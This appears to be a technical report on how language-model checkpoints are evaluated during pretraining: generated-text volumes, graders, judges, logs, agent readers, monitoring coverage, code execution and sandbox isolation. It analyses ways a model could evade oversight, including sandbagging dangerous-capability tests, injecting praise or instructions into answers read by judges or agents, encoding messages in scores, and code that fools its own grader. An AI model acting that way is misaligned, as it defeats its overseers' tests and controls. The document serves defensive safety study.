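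A probe helps with isolation because each later test produces one number per question, as likelihood scoring does. But the probe can only predict success at the kind of task researchers trained it on. If a checkpoint acquired a skill that no earlier checkpoint had, such as breaking into a computer, the probe would have had no successful examples to learn from.

### How much text a run could produce

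None of these sources gives a total for the text a model writes during pretraining, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that a developer tests a model on HumanEval at the interval that OLMo-core uses for fixed text. HumanEval has 164 problems. Assume that the model writes 16 programs for each problem and that a program averages 300 tokens:

164 problems × 16 samples × 300 tokens = 787,200 tokens per checkpoint

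The first stage of Olmo 3 7B ended at step 1,413,814, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* records. A test every 1,000 steps would make 1,413 tests:

787,200 tokens × 1,413 tests ≈ 1.1 billion tokens

The model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in the same period, about 5,300 times as many as it would have generated.

The numbers of problems and training steps are facts, but the 16 samples, the 300 tokens and the test frequency of once every 1,000 steps are assumptions. That frequency is probably too high for Olmo 3, because the evaluator that runs every 1,000 steps doesn't generate text. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions for a run of the same length.

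| Test | Tokens per test | Number of tests | Total generated | Compared with training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring only, every 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,413 | 0 | None |
| Seven short samples, every 2,000 steps | 112 | 706 | 79,000 | 1 token in 75 million |
| HumanEval, 16 samples, every 10,000 steps | 787,200 | 141 | 111 million | 0.002% |
| HumanEval, 16 samples, every 1,000 steps | 787,200 | 1,413 | 1.1 billion | 0.02% |
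| Six benchmarks, 8 samples, every 1,000 steps | 42 million | 1,413 | 59 billion | 1% |

The second row uses nanochat's default settings. The last row uses the six sets of test questions from Liu and colleagues, again with 300 tokens per answer. It is an extreme case because one such test can take an hour.

The total in the last row is about 750,000 times the total in the second. The amount of text depends much more on the choice of tests than on the length of the run. The phrase "the developer samples from the model during pretraining" is true of both rows, so by itself it gives very little idea of how much text the model generates.

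Even in the extreme case, the model trains on about 100 times as much text as it generates. This ratio is useful for judging cost but is a poor measure of danger, because the number of harmful programs doesn't depend on the size of the training corpus. The central estimate of 1.1 billion generated tokens amounts to about 3.7 million short programs. If one in a million did something harmful when executed, the run would include three or four harmful programs.

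Testing at fixed step intervals spreads the tests evenly through training, although the model's ability grows unevenly. Judging by the checkpoint positions in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Olmo 3 7B used about 2.1 million tokens per step in mid-training, so 100 billion tokens took about 48,000 steps. At one test per 1,000 steps, mid-training adds 47 tests to the 1,413 in the first stage. In the central estimate, those 47 tests would generate about 37 million tokens, or 3% of the total, but these would come from the most capable versions of the model so far.

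### Schedules for safety tests

The tests described so far measure ordinary skills, such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Developers use them to build a better model. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, follow different schedules, and developers disclose much less about when they run them during training.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm from developing and storing a model as well as from using it, so an unfinished model could count as a risk.

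The commitments about timing are looser. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but models within the framework's scope do go through tests before deployment to show whether they have reached a new level of risk. OpenAI may also run lighter tests from time to time, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed materially.

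The framework doesn't specify how often to test a model during pretraining, or whether those tests would use likelihood scoring, written answers or running code. The assessment process applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployment, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. An undeployed checkpoint doesn't clearly fall into either group.

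The company may still test such checkpoints, because the framework sets out legal commitments and staff may do a good deal more than it requires. OpenAI also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is a good reason to test more than once. But an outsider can't tell from the framework how often an unfinished model writes text, or whether the company tested a model halfway through pretraining.

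Snapshots of Anthropic's Claude 4 models were tested during training, as nostalgebraist discusses. But training can include post-training, so this doesn't establish how many of the tests, if any, took place during pretraining.

A developer that tests for dangerous abilities only after each fourfold increase in training compute can leave long gaps between tests. If the last test came at the end of a first stage as long as Olmo 3 7B's, the one before it would have come at about step 353,000, a quarter of the way through. The developer might run more than 1,000 tests of ordinary skills between those two tests.

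A test schedule based on increases in compute would suit mid-training even less well. For Olmo 3 7B, mid-training increased the number of training tokens by only about 1.7%, far too little to trigger another test, however much the model improved. To catch such gains, a developer would also need to schedule tests around changes in the training data.

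## Who and what reads the generated text

In the HumanEval estimate above, a checkpoint writes 2,624 short programs in one test, and people see very little of that text. A program grades it, other software may store it, and an engineer might look at a few answers. The effects a piece of text can have depend on how much of it reaches each of these readers and what they can do next.

A partly trained model might answer the question "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. How many are left?" with "12 trays of 8 rolls is 96 rolls. 96 − 70 = 26. The answer is 26." It might then make up a second question, about a farmer with 40 sheep.

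### The grading program

The text first goes to an extractor, a short piece of code that looks for the final answer. A typical extractor searches for the words "The answer is" and keeps the number that follows. Here it keeps "26" and drops the rest. The grader then compares "26" with the answer key and records a 1. lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source package for testing language models, supports answer extraction, other clean-up of the output, and several answers per question.

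The scoring program reduces the model's answer, perhaps 50 tokens long, to one bit of information. It can only add that result to a total and go on to the next question, unless a specially written answer exploits a flaw in the software. Because of that risk, OpenAI now also isolates programs that process model output.

The grader reads so little of the text that it can easily make mistakes. If the model had written "so the baker has 26 rolls", the extractor would have found nothing and the grader would have marked a correct answer wrong. An extractor that takes the last number would handle that sentence, but it would return a count of sheep from the original answer.

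Such errors may be large for base models, which have had little practice at formatting answers. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents post-train small, finished base models, with ten hours and one GPU for each attempt. On a test of whether a model can write correct requests to software functions, the base model Qwen3-4B scored 0 before post-training and 100 afterwards. The model is unlikely to have learned the whole skill from nothing in ten hours, so much of the gap probably came from formatting. An unfinished model can therefore score low despite having considerable ability, and someone has to read its answers to find out.

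### A second model as judge

Exact matching doesn't work for essays or medical advice, because a developer can't list every good answer in advance. Developers often use a second language model to grade these answers. The test program gives this judge the question, the whole answer and perhaps a list of criteria. The judge usually returns only a score, but sometimes adds a short explanation.

The judge receives the answer as part of its prompt, so wording unrelated to quality can affect the grade. An answer that ends "This response meets every criterion and deserves full marks" might get a higher score for it. If the judge can only return a score, the worst outcome is a wrong grade. If the developer has given it tools, such as web search or file access, text in the answer could also influence how it uses them.

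The judge may also run on another company's computers. Yu and colleagues' instructions to their agents allow calls to outside services for grading, but not for making training data. A developer who grades answers this way sends the tested model's text outside its own systems, which matters more for isolation than saving the text to a local disk.

Judges probably read much less text from unfinished models than from assistants, because developers learn so little from the results. On ArenaHard, a writing test that uses a judge, the four base models in the AutoTrainess experiments averaged 1.3, while their makers' post-trained versions averaged 70.2. On a set of school mathematics problems with exact answers, the base models averaged 20.4 and the post-trained versions 87.0. The mathematics problems are therefore more useful for following a base model's progress. These were small models, though,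 and a larger one with many instructions in its mid-training data might do better with a judge.

### Logs, caches and dashboards

The test no longer needs the text after it is graded, but common tools often keep it. The Python function that runs lm-evaluation-harness has an option, on by default, to write out every output and test question for later analysis. Cerebras offers the same option for tests that run inside its training program. It also lets engineers cache the model's responses in a database, so that a repeated test can reuse them instead of generating them again.

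The lmms-eval *User Guide* describes a different default. In this related package, which is for models that also handle images and video, engineers must set an extra flag to get the outputs. If they also turn on the cache, the software stores each run's responses and then merges them into one shared database.

The full answer about the rolls may therefore survive for as long as the disk does. Deleting it to save space is unnecessary, since the 1.1 billion tokens in the central estimate for a whole run would take up only 4.5 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. The text has no effect while it sits in a log, but people and programs that had no part in the test can open the log years later.

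Outsiders can sometimes read the generated text too. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* describes a testing tool that saves the details of each answer to a local folder by default. One setting uploads those details to Hugging Face's website as a dataset named after the model, and another makes the dataset public. Both are off by default. If a user turns them on, anyone can download the answers, including a company collecting text to train its next model.

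Dashboards, the web pages of charts that engineers watch during a run, mostly show numbers. AMD's *Logging and experiment tracking* lists what one training program can send to a dashboard, including the learning rate, the batch size, memory use and a measure of how well the model predicts text held back from training. None of these includes text generated by the model. The software in Aleph Alpha's *Weights and Biases Integration with Eval-Framework* automatically sends test scores to Weights & Biases, a web service for tracking experiments. It can also upload the results as files, which colleagues can view there. MosaicML's add-on also logs the model's responses.

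Some log formats let a reader skip the generated text. Inspect, a testing package from the UK's AI Security Institute, stores general information about a test in a header, separately from the individual answers, so a program can sort through hundreds of test logs by loading only their headers.

### Engineers

An engineer can open the log and read any of the answers, but doesn't have time to read many. At three-quarters of a word per token, the 2,624 programs from one checkpoint come to about 590,000 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take 41 hours, and code is slower to read than prose. nanochat prints seven samples, which take about 20 seconds to read.

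An engineer is most likely to read the generated text when a score looks odd. A quick look at the mathematics answers would turn up two problems that the score doesn't show. The engineer would see "so the baker has 26 rolls" marked 0 and could fix the extractor. They would also see the made-up sheep question and could add a rule that stops the model after its first answer.

Engineers can also do far more with what they read than a grading program can. They can change the training data, stop the run, copy the text into a message or give the model a new tool. This is why the forum proposal treats the people who evaluate checkpoints as part of the sandbox boundary. The proposal matters only if a person reads the dangerous passage, and nobody will read most answers.

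### An AI agent that reads the samples

In AutoTrainess, an AI agent takes over the engineer's job. The system is for post-training finished base models, not for pretraining, but its public instructions show exactly what such an agent reads.

In each round, the agent plans a change, prepares training data, trains the model, tests it and writes up the result. After each test it has to save the raw output and produce a file of 15 randomly selected answers, each with the question, the correct answer and the score. It then describes the one to three main failures and classifies each as a problem with the data, the training, or the way the test prompted the model. The unreadable answer about the rolls would belong in the last group. The agent uses this diagnosis to help plan the next round.

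Yu and colleagues checked how much the testing instructions mattered by removing them. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the overall score for Qwen3-4B fell from 32.6 to 24.0, below the 26.7 the agent achieved with no special instructions. In a test of medical advice, the agent with the full instructions noticed what the model still did badly, such as guidance for travellers and answers in other languages, and wrote new training examples for those areas. Without the full instructions, it mostly kept the same data and tried different random seeds and training settings.

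This is decent evidence that reading answers helps, but removing the instructions also raised the share of testing commands that failed from 7.6% to 22.8%. Some of the lost points probably came from those failures rather than from a lack of samples to read.

An agent that reads generated text poses a greater isolation risk than a grading program, because it can run commands and start training. If an answer contained an instruction addressed to the agent, the agent might follow it, and in this system no person has to approve the next round. The experiments measured test scores and the agent's working habits, but not whether it resists such instructions.

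Random selection gives some protection. If a model put a manipulative message in one of 2,624 answers, a sample of 15 would include it about 0.6% of the time. The model would have to put such a message in about 120 answers for an even chance that at least one reached the reader, and a simple search of the log could then find them. The same arithmetic applies to a human reader. The protection is weaker if the reader looks at failures instead of a random sample, because a model could fail on purpose to get its answers read.

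An agent could read the samples from a pretraining checkpoint in the same way, since the log looks the same, but it couldn't try as many changes. The agents in AutoTrainess could retrain a small model repeatedly within ten hours, whereas a pretraining run can take weeks.

### How scores change the training

An evaluation normally doesn't change the model's weights, but its results can affect the model through the decisions developers make. If a score falls, they may look for bad data, as the team behind Bielik did. They may compare small models to choose the training data for a large one. They may also stop a run that is going badly or resume from an earlier checkpoint.

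In AutoTrainess, this process runs quickly and can be traced, because the agents recorded what they changed and whether the score improved. They continued from the best model 322 times and returned to the base model only 133 times, so one good result shaped much of what followed. Most attempts produced no improvement. In the runs used to compare sets of instructions, agents with the full version went from training to testing 111 times and kept 7 improvements.

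The changes that worked tended to make the training more like the test. Choosing data similar to the benchmark improved the result in 8 of 26 attempts, and changing the format of the model's prompts improved it in 7 of 31. Training the model on pairs of better and worse answers helped in 1 of 35.

If a pretraining team chooses its data by benchmark score, the model may become good at the benchmark without becoming equally good at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. This can happen without anyone intending it. Likelihood scoring doesn't prevent it, because the feedback comes from using the score to choose data, not from generating text.

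### How much influence a score carries

Information theory gives a limit on how much a model could convey through each kind of record:

maximum bits = log₂(number of possible results)

If a HumanEval test runs 2,624 programs, the number that pass has 2,625 possible values, so it can carry at most 11.4 bits. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so the text of a single 300-token program can carry almost 5,000 bits.

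| What the reader receives | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One answer, marked right or wrong | 1 bit |
| The total score | 11.4 bits |
| A right-or-wrong mark for every answer | 2,624 bits |
| The full text of 15 answers | About 75,000 bits |
| The full text of all 2,624 answers | About 13 million bits |

Real text carries much less information than the maximum, because most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them. Even at one bit per token, the 15 answers would hold 4,500 bits, about 400 times as much as the total score.

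A developer's decision based on a score can carry even less information than the score itself. Choosing whether to continue or stop a run takes one bit, and choosing among eight checkpoints takes three. The number of bits is a smaller difference between a score and a paragraph than where the options come from. With a score, the developer lists the options, while a paragraph can suggest an action the reader had never considered.

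If a developer recorded a HumanEval total every 1,000 steps, the 1,413 totals over a training run could hold about 16,000 bits, enough for a page of writing. To use them as a message, though, a model would have to control its scores precisely despite sampling noise.

A much simpler way for a model to exert influence is to do badly on a test on purpose. If the test decides whether the model counts as dangerous, one bit is enough, because a false "no" could lead to weaker security for the rest of its development. The number of bits measures how many different outcomes a model could cause through a test, not how serious they would be.

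### Test answers as training data

The text itself would influence a model more directly if someone trained on it. A developer might deliberately collect the best answers as training examples. It could also happen by accident, if test logs are public and a web crawler gathering training data picks them up.

Generated text that looks harmless can still affect a model trained on it. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The effect largely vanished when the two models came from different base models.

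The checkpoints of one pretraining run share a starting point, so they meet the condition. But a strong effect is unlikely, partly because an earlier checkpoint has few traits to pass on that a later one lacks. The copy in the experiment also trained only on the other model's output, whereas text from mid-run tests would, on the central estimate, be a tiny share of a pretraining run's data. The risk would be greater if the text came from a related model that had picked up a bad habit in post-training.

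*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what appears in its written reasoning. This control makes the model harder to supervise by reading its reasoning.

No developer discussed here describes training a model on its own answers from mid-run tests. This is only weak evidence that none do, because few companies publish the full contents of their training data. The closest case is again AutoTrainess, where the agents sometimes trained a model on model-generated text, but they wrote that text for training rather than reusing test answers. Their rules banned any data that might overlap with the benchmark, which seems to rule out answers to its questions.

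Such a ban is ordinary good practice. A model that has trained on the answers to a test will score too well on it, so developers who want accurate scores already have a reason to keep test text out of the training data. But they can only exclude text they recognise, and they could miss a mislabelled file or a copy on a public website.

### What OpenAI's monitoring covers

Developers can also have software read a model's output to catch bad behavior rather than to grade it. In the monitoring system that OpenAI announced in August 2026, automated investigators examine the model's actions with its tools, any reasoning it wrote and the whole sequence of events. They look for data theft, unauthorised access, destruction and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an important security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages staff, who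 are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

This reads the text far more attentively than an engineer with 15 samples does, but the general requirement covers only reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and only for models at least as capable as Sol.

By that wording, the requirement doesn't appear to cover a text-only test of a base checkpoint, such as the question about the rolls, because the model uses no tools. A programming test is harder to classify because the model only writes text, but the test program then runs it. Whether the test "involves tools" depends on whether the interpreter counts as a tool.

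The announcement doesn't explain how to compare a half-trained base model with Sol under the capability condition. The half-trained model may do much worse than Sol on practical tasks even if the finished version will do much better. A developer could reasonably judge a checkpoint by what it can do now or by what the finished model is likely to do, and the second approach would bring many more tests under the rule.

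Other OpenAI statements have a similar emphasis. According to a news article reposted by the office of US Rep. Lieu, the company announced monitoring for "all agentic applications" of its Astra model, including training and evaluation. In an agentic application, the model takes actions, so a written mathematics answer wouldn't obviously count. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it too names a stage other than pretraining.

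OpenAI explained this choice by saying it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, where a capable model can reach tools, sensitive systems and networks. Monitoring is also expensive, so it makes little sense to start with a maths test that has an exact-match grader. The rule is a minimum, and OpenAI may monitor more.

Reading the text is also becoming a weaker safeguard, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models' visible reasoning reveals less than it used to.

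OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that may cover plain text tests in a different way. This central software connects to every research job in which a model generates output, including sampling for evaluations and data processing, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Taken literally, "every research job" includes a base checkpoint writing answers to mathematics problems. But Control Room tracks and stops jobs, while separate monitoring systems look for misbehavior. OpenAI might therefore be able to stop such a test within seconds even if nothing except the grader reads its answers.

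## How generated code is run and scored

A grading program can mark the question about the bakery rolls just by comparing "26" with the answer key. Code is harder to grade because two correct programs for the same task can look completely different. The grader has to run the generated code and check what it does, usually without anyone having read the code first.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, examined scoring a model's program by comparing its wording with that of a known solution. Programs that didn't work often scored higher than programs that did. The researchers therefore judged code by whether it passed tests instead, as programmers do. They created HumanEval for this purpose, and much of today's test software copies its procedure. They took the idea of pass@k from a 2019 paper by other researchers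 but worked out a better way to estimate it.

### HumanEval step by step

HumanEval's 164 Python problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems from scratch because their model had trained on code from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems.

EvalScope's *HumanEval*, a page from the manual of a testing package, reproduces the first problem. The model must write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It receives the opening lines of a Python file, with the function's name, its inputs and a short description that includes two examples. It then continues the file, a task that suits a base model.

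The test program stops sampling when the model starts a new line with a function, a class, a comment, an `if` or a `print`. Otherwise the model would probably keep writing functions, much as it made up a question about sheep after answering the one about rolls.

Suppose that the model writes a loop that compares each number only with the next one in the list. The test program adds the checks below the model's function, and then a last line that starts them. Here is a shortened version of the result:

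```
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[i + 1]) < threshold:
            return True
    return False

def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([2.0, 5.0, 2.0], 0.1) == True

check(has_close_elements)
```

Hugging Face publishes a version of OpenAI's code for the next part, which works like this:

1. The test program starts a separate Python process for the joined file.
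2. The new process moves to a temporary folder and disables a list of Python functions, including ones that delete files or start other programs. A comment in the code warns that this is not a security sandbox.
3. The process hides anything the file prints, starts a timer and executes the file.
4. If the file runs to the end without an error, the result is "passed". An error makes it "failed", and running out of time makes it "timed out". If the process is still alive one second after the limit, the test program kills it.

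The function above fails because it never compares the two 2.0s, which have another number between them. It gives the right answer for both examples in the problem's description, and an engineer skimming the code could easily miss the mistake.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a faulty program can pass a few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and the pass@1 of the models it evaluated fell by up to 19.3%.

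The model's code also runs in the same process as the checks, so it can interfere with its own grading. For example, a function could return an object that Python treats as equal to everything, and every check would succeed. The grader in *Code execution*, a software guide, is easier to fool. It runs the joined file as a script and counts it as correct if it ends with exit code 0, the usual sign that a program finished normally. A file that exits without an error before it reaches the checks also ends with code 0, so it is counted as correct. Hugging Face's version would record an early exit as a failure.

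### Why pass@k takes so many runs

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for one problem and 2 of them pass. The estimate of pass@5 is the chance that 5 programs picked at random from the 10 include at least one that passes.

It is easier to count the selections that contain only failures. There are 8 failed programs, and 56 ways to choose 5 of them. There are 252 ways to choose 5 programs from all 10. So the chance of picking only failures is 56 / 252, or about 0.22, and pass@5 is about 0.78. In general, if c of n programs pass:

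pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For pass@1 the formula gives 1 − 8/10, or 0.20, which is the share of programs that passed. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Calculating 1 − 0.8⁵, which treats 0.20 as the model's true success rate, gives only 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average.

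The formula needs at least k programs per problem, so pass@100 needs at least 100. Extra programs make the estimate steadier, particularly for problems the model rarely solves. On one of the problems that Chen and colleagues print, their model succeeded 0.5% of the time. A developer who drew 10 programs for that problem would have only about a 5% chance of seeing at least one success, and would usually conclude that the model couldn't solve it. With 200 programs, that chance rises to 63%.

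Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem, or 32,800 in total. Their main model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. In the example provided with OpenAI's public test software, executing 32,800 programs takes about 16 minutes, or 34 programs a second. A developer who ran this many programs every 10,000 steps in a training run as long as Olmo 3 7B's would execute about 4.6 million programs that nobody had read.

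Recent tests usually use far fewer programs. NVIDIA's *bigcode-evaluation-harness*, a package of code tests, generates 20 programs per HumanEval problem by default, or 3,280 in total. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter model, used 4 per problem, or 656 in total, and reported the average share that passed.

The choice of k also affects what kind of code the model writes. For a mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, and varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who measures pass@100 therefore runs more programs than one who measures pass@1, and those programs are more unusual.

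### Permission to run the code

OpenAI's instructions strongly encourage people to run the HumanEval software only inside a robust sandbox, as OpenAI did for the original experiments. OpenAI also commented out the line that executes the model's code, so users have to edit the file before that code will run. OpenAI did this so that they would see the warning.

Other packages instead require the user to allow code execution through a setting. Hugging Face's code_eval stops with an error unless the user has set the variable `HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL` to 1. The error message says that openly malicious code is highly unlikely in this test, but warns that a model's code may be destructive because the model lacks ability or alignment. A model still in training is especially likely to lack ability.

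lm-evaluation-harness runs tests marked as unsafe only if the user turns on `confirm_run_unsafe_code`, which is off by default. Otherwise, the software stops before the model generates any text.

BigCode, an open project on language models for code, has a test package with a similar setting, `allow_code_execution`. Cerebras leaves execution to a procedure separate from its training program and keeps this setting off in its version of the package. That version saves the model's programs to a file labelled with the training step, and stops with an error if the user asks it to run them.

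Apart from safety, a practical reason to separate generating programs from executing them is that execution needs only ordinary processors, so doing it on the training cluster would waste expensive hardware. Hugging Face's *Multilingual Code Evaluation LeaderBoard Guide* tells users to generate the programs on GPUs and then execute them in a Docker container, a package that gives a program its own files and software.

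| Software | Default behavior | What the user must do to run the code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's HumanEval software | The line that executes code is inactive | Edit the file |
| Hugging Face's code_eval | Stops with a warning | Set a variable |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Stops with an error | Turn on a setting |
| Cerebras's version of the BigCode package | Saves the code | Run it with other software |
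| NVIDIA's version of the BigCode package | Runs the code | Nothing, because the command already includes permission |
| EvalScope | Runs the code on the user's own machine | Nothing |

NVIDIA supplies its version as a container, which may be why the permission is already in the command. EvalScope's manual strongly recommends a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on.

The permission settings stop people from unknowingly running a test that executes code, but they don't check whether a sandbox is present. An engineer who puts the setting in a script also gives permission for every later checkpoint the script tests. The manual for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), a recent release of lm-evaluation-harness, shows how to test a partly trained model by adding its step number to the command. The same script can therefore run code from a model that can barely write Python and, weeks later,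 from one that writes it well.

### One function or a whole repository

HumanEval problems usually take fewer than 20 lines to solve, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, so drawing 10 or 20 answers to each takes little compute. SWE-bench is much harder. The model receives a description of a real problem from GitHub and the project's whole repository, meaning the files that make up the software. It may have to change several files without breaking the rest of the project.

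The model works as an agent. It writes a command, such as one that searches the files, and the surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the model's text. The model reads the output and writes its next command. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, when the model has finished, the grading software applies its changes to the project in a Docker container and runs tests to see whether they solved the problem. The model's code therefore runs many times during the attempt and again during grading.

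*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a study of mid-training, tested its fine-tuned models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. The models had three attempts at each problem, with up to 200 turns per attempt, so one test could take 300,000 turns. By comparison, *No Second Run* executed 656 programs for HumanEval.

The bigger difference for isolation is that an agent sees the results of its commands, so if an attempt to open a file fails, it can try another way. Its commands also change the computer it is working on, which affects what it reads next. In HumanEval, the model finishes writing before its program runs, so it can't respond to a failure.

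### Which of these tests developers run on base models

Developers routinely run single-function tests on base models. *No Second Run* used HumanEval, a version of it with extra checks, and MultiPL-E, which translates simple Python problems into other programming languages. It gave each program 15 seconds to compile and 15 seconds to run. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* includes HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, in its suite for base models. *Code (olmo3:base:code)*, a set of notes on Olmo 3's tests, lists six collections of programming problems for the base model, all graded by running the generated code.

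MultiPL-E makes execution a little harder to control, because disabling risky Python functions doesn't restrict shell scripts. NVIDIA's package offers the benchmark in 19 languages, including the shell, which people use to give commands directly to an operating system.

Developers usually run repository tests after pretraining. *No Second Run* used agent tests only for comparisons with post-trained models, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* ran SWE-bench only after fine-tuning. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, found that developers across the field used agent tests almost exclusively after post-training, partly because a base model has never learned the format that agent software expects.

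Qin and colleagues then showed that a base model can take these tests without any change to its weights. They made three changes to the software around the model:

- They wrote the whole session as one document, similar to the command logs that a model sees in pretraining, so that the model only had to continue it.
- They began each document with a few steps from a finished model's attempt. These steps might show where the relevant files were, but did not reveal the solution.
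- They gave the model one hint if it tried to submit its work without having edited a file, and one if it kept repeating the same command.

Six open base models tested on SWE-bench Verified solved between 7% and 38% of tasks per attempt with one agent program, and between 4% and 39% with another. The researchers also checked whether models cheated by using outside network access, and found little such cheating.

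They also tested how well nine checkpoints from the pretraining of their own 30-billion-parameter model could act on a computer. Pass@1 rose from 10.15% at the end of the second of five stages to 27.30% at the end of the third. It finished at 30.65%, before any post-training. The third stage was the first to include records of agents at work, but it also trained the model on longer documents, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

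By contrast, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) reported the same month, in *Before They Can Solve*, that base models score near zero on full repository tests because they can't operate the agent software. Both studies included Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which solved more than a third of tasks in the experiments by Qin and colleagues, so the setup probably explains much of the disagreement. A base model that scores zero may still be able to act as an agent if it is given a more familiar format and a few steps to copy.

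These reports show which tests developers run on base models, but most cover finished base models. The nine checkpoints are the clearest evidence of agent tests at several points during one pretraining run, but they come from a research project rather than a developer's account of its normal routine.

### Scoring a known solution instead

A developer can avoid running the model's code by measuring the likelihood the model assigns to a solution that already works. Qin and colleagues cite Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which used this kind of score on a collection of code to choose a base model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has explored the same method with records of agents at work.

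Yu, Bukharin and colleagues developed a more selective version. They replayed finished models' successful attempts at repository tasks, rerunning the tests after every code change to find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests passed. They then gave a base model everything before that step and measured its bits per byte on the step itself. Preparing this evaluation requires running the finished models' code, but the base model doesn't generate any text.

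The researchers did this for ten base models and compared the scores with the post-trained versions' results on SWE-bench Verified. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists have the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Bits per byte on the decisive step, which is measured without running any of the model's code, predicted agent performance well, with a correlation of 0.964. HumanEval, which runs a great deal of the model's code, had a correlation of −0.394, which is best read as no useful relationship with only ten models.

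But likelihood scoring doesn't show whether the model would write a working program itself. In the problem about close numbers, for example, the known solution is about 250 bytes long. Where it compares a distance with the threshold, a model might give the correct sign, `<`, a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one, `>`, a probability of 0.5. If the rest of the program scores the same, the broken program scores better than the working one, though only by about 0.001 bits per byte.

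Conversely, a model can score poorly on a problem it can solve. Suppose the known solution compares every pair of numbers. A model might be more likely to write a solution that sorts the list first and then compares neighbouring numbers, which is also correct, so it may give the known solution a low probability.

Likelihood scoring also doesn't show how an agent works through a task, because it scores a solution someone else wrote. Qin and colleagues could see from their tests whether a checkpoint explored the files, tested its own changes and recovered from mistakes.

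Yu, Bukharin and colleagues addressed some of these problems with two further tests. The first shows the model the decisive step alongside three alternatives that fail, and records which letter the model gives the highest probability. This checks whether the model can distinguish a working change from a broken one, again without running its code, and had a rank correlation of 0.903. The second has the model write its own continuation from just before the decisive step, up to 16 times, and runs the project's tests on each. It accepts any working solution and had the highest correlation, 0.988. With only ten models, though, the advantage over 0.964 is too small to show that running the code improved the ranking.

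## How well the code sandboxes are isolated

Once a model's code runs, the harm it can do depends on the sandbox. That word covers everything from a temporary folder on an engineer's laptop to a cluster of machines with no route to the internet, so four questions describe a sandbox better than its name does:

- What can the code read?
- What can it change?
- What can it contact?
- What survives after it stops?

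These questions matter most when a test shares a machine with a training run. If a training program ran a checkpoint's HumanEval answers there without any isolation, the generated code could read the weights and any passwords stored on the machine for the company's storage. It could delete a checkpoint, alter the training data, or leave behind a file that another program opens days later, for example when training restarts after a crash. It could also connect to other machines in the cluster, which need a fast network between them even if none of them can reach the internet.

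A sandbox can be well isolated in one respect and poorly isolated in another. Blocking network access doesn't protect the files on the disk, and making files read-only doesn't stop code from sending copies elsewhere. Isolation between sessions can also fail, even if the other protections work. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of the sandbox in one of OpenAI's GPT products, where one session could open files that a user had uploaded in another.

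### From a separate process to a virtual machine

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the program has permission. The common kinds of sandbox differ in which kernel receives the request and what that kernel can access. A generated program that tries to open a file containing an engineer's password can illustrate these differences.

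A separate process has its own memory, and the test program can kill it if it runs too long. But the process normally runs under the engineer's account, so the kernel lets it open any file that account can read.

A container gives the program its own files, process list and network settings. The program can't read a password file in an engineer's folder unless someone has shared that folder with the container to get data in or results out. The host computer's kernel still handles the program's requests, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program out. Excessive permissions also weaken the isolation, and Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

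gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs in user space, which means that it runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's special powers. It receives the request to open the password file and finds no such file. gVisor still needs the host's kernel for some of its own work, but it uses a narrower range of system calls, so the generated program has fewer ways to reach a flaw in the host.

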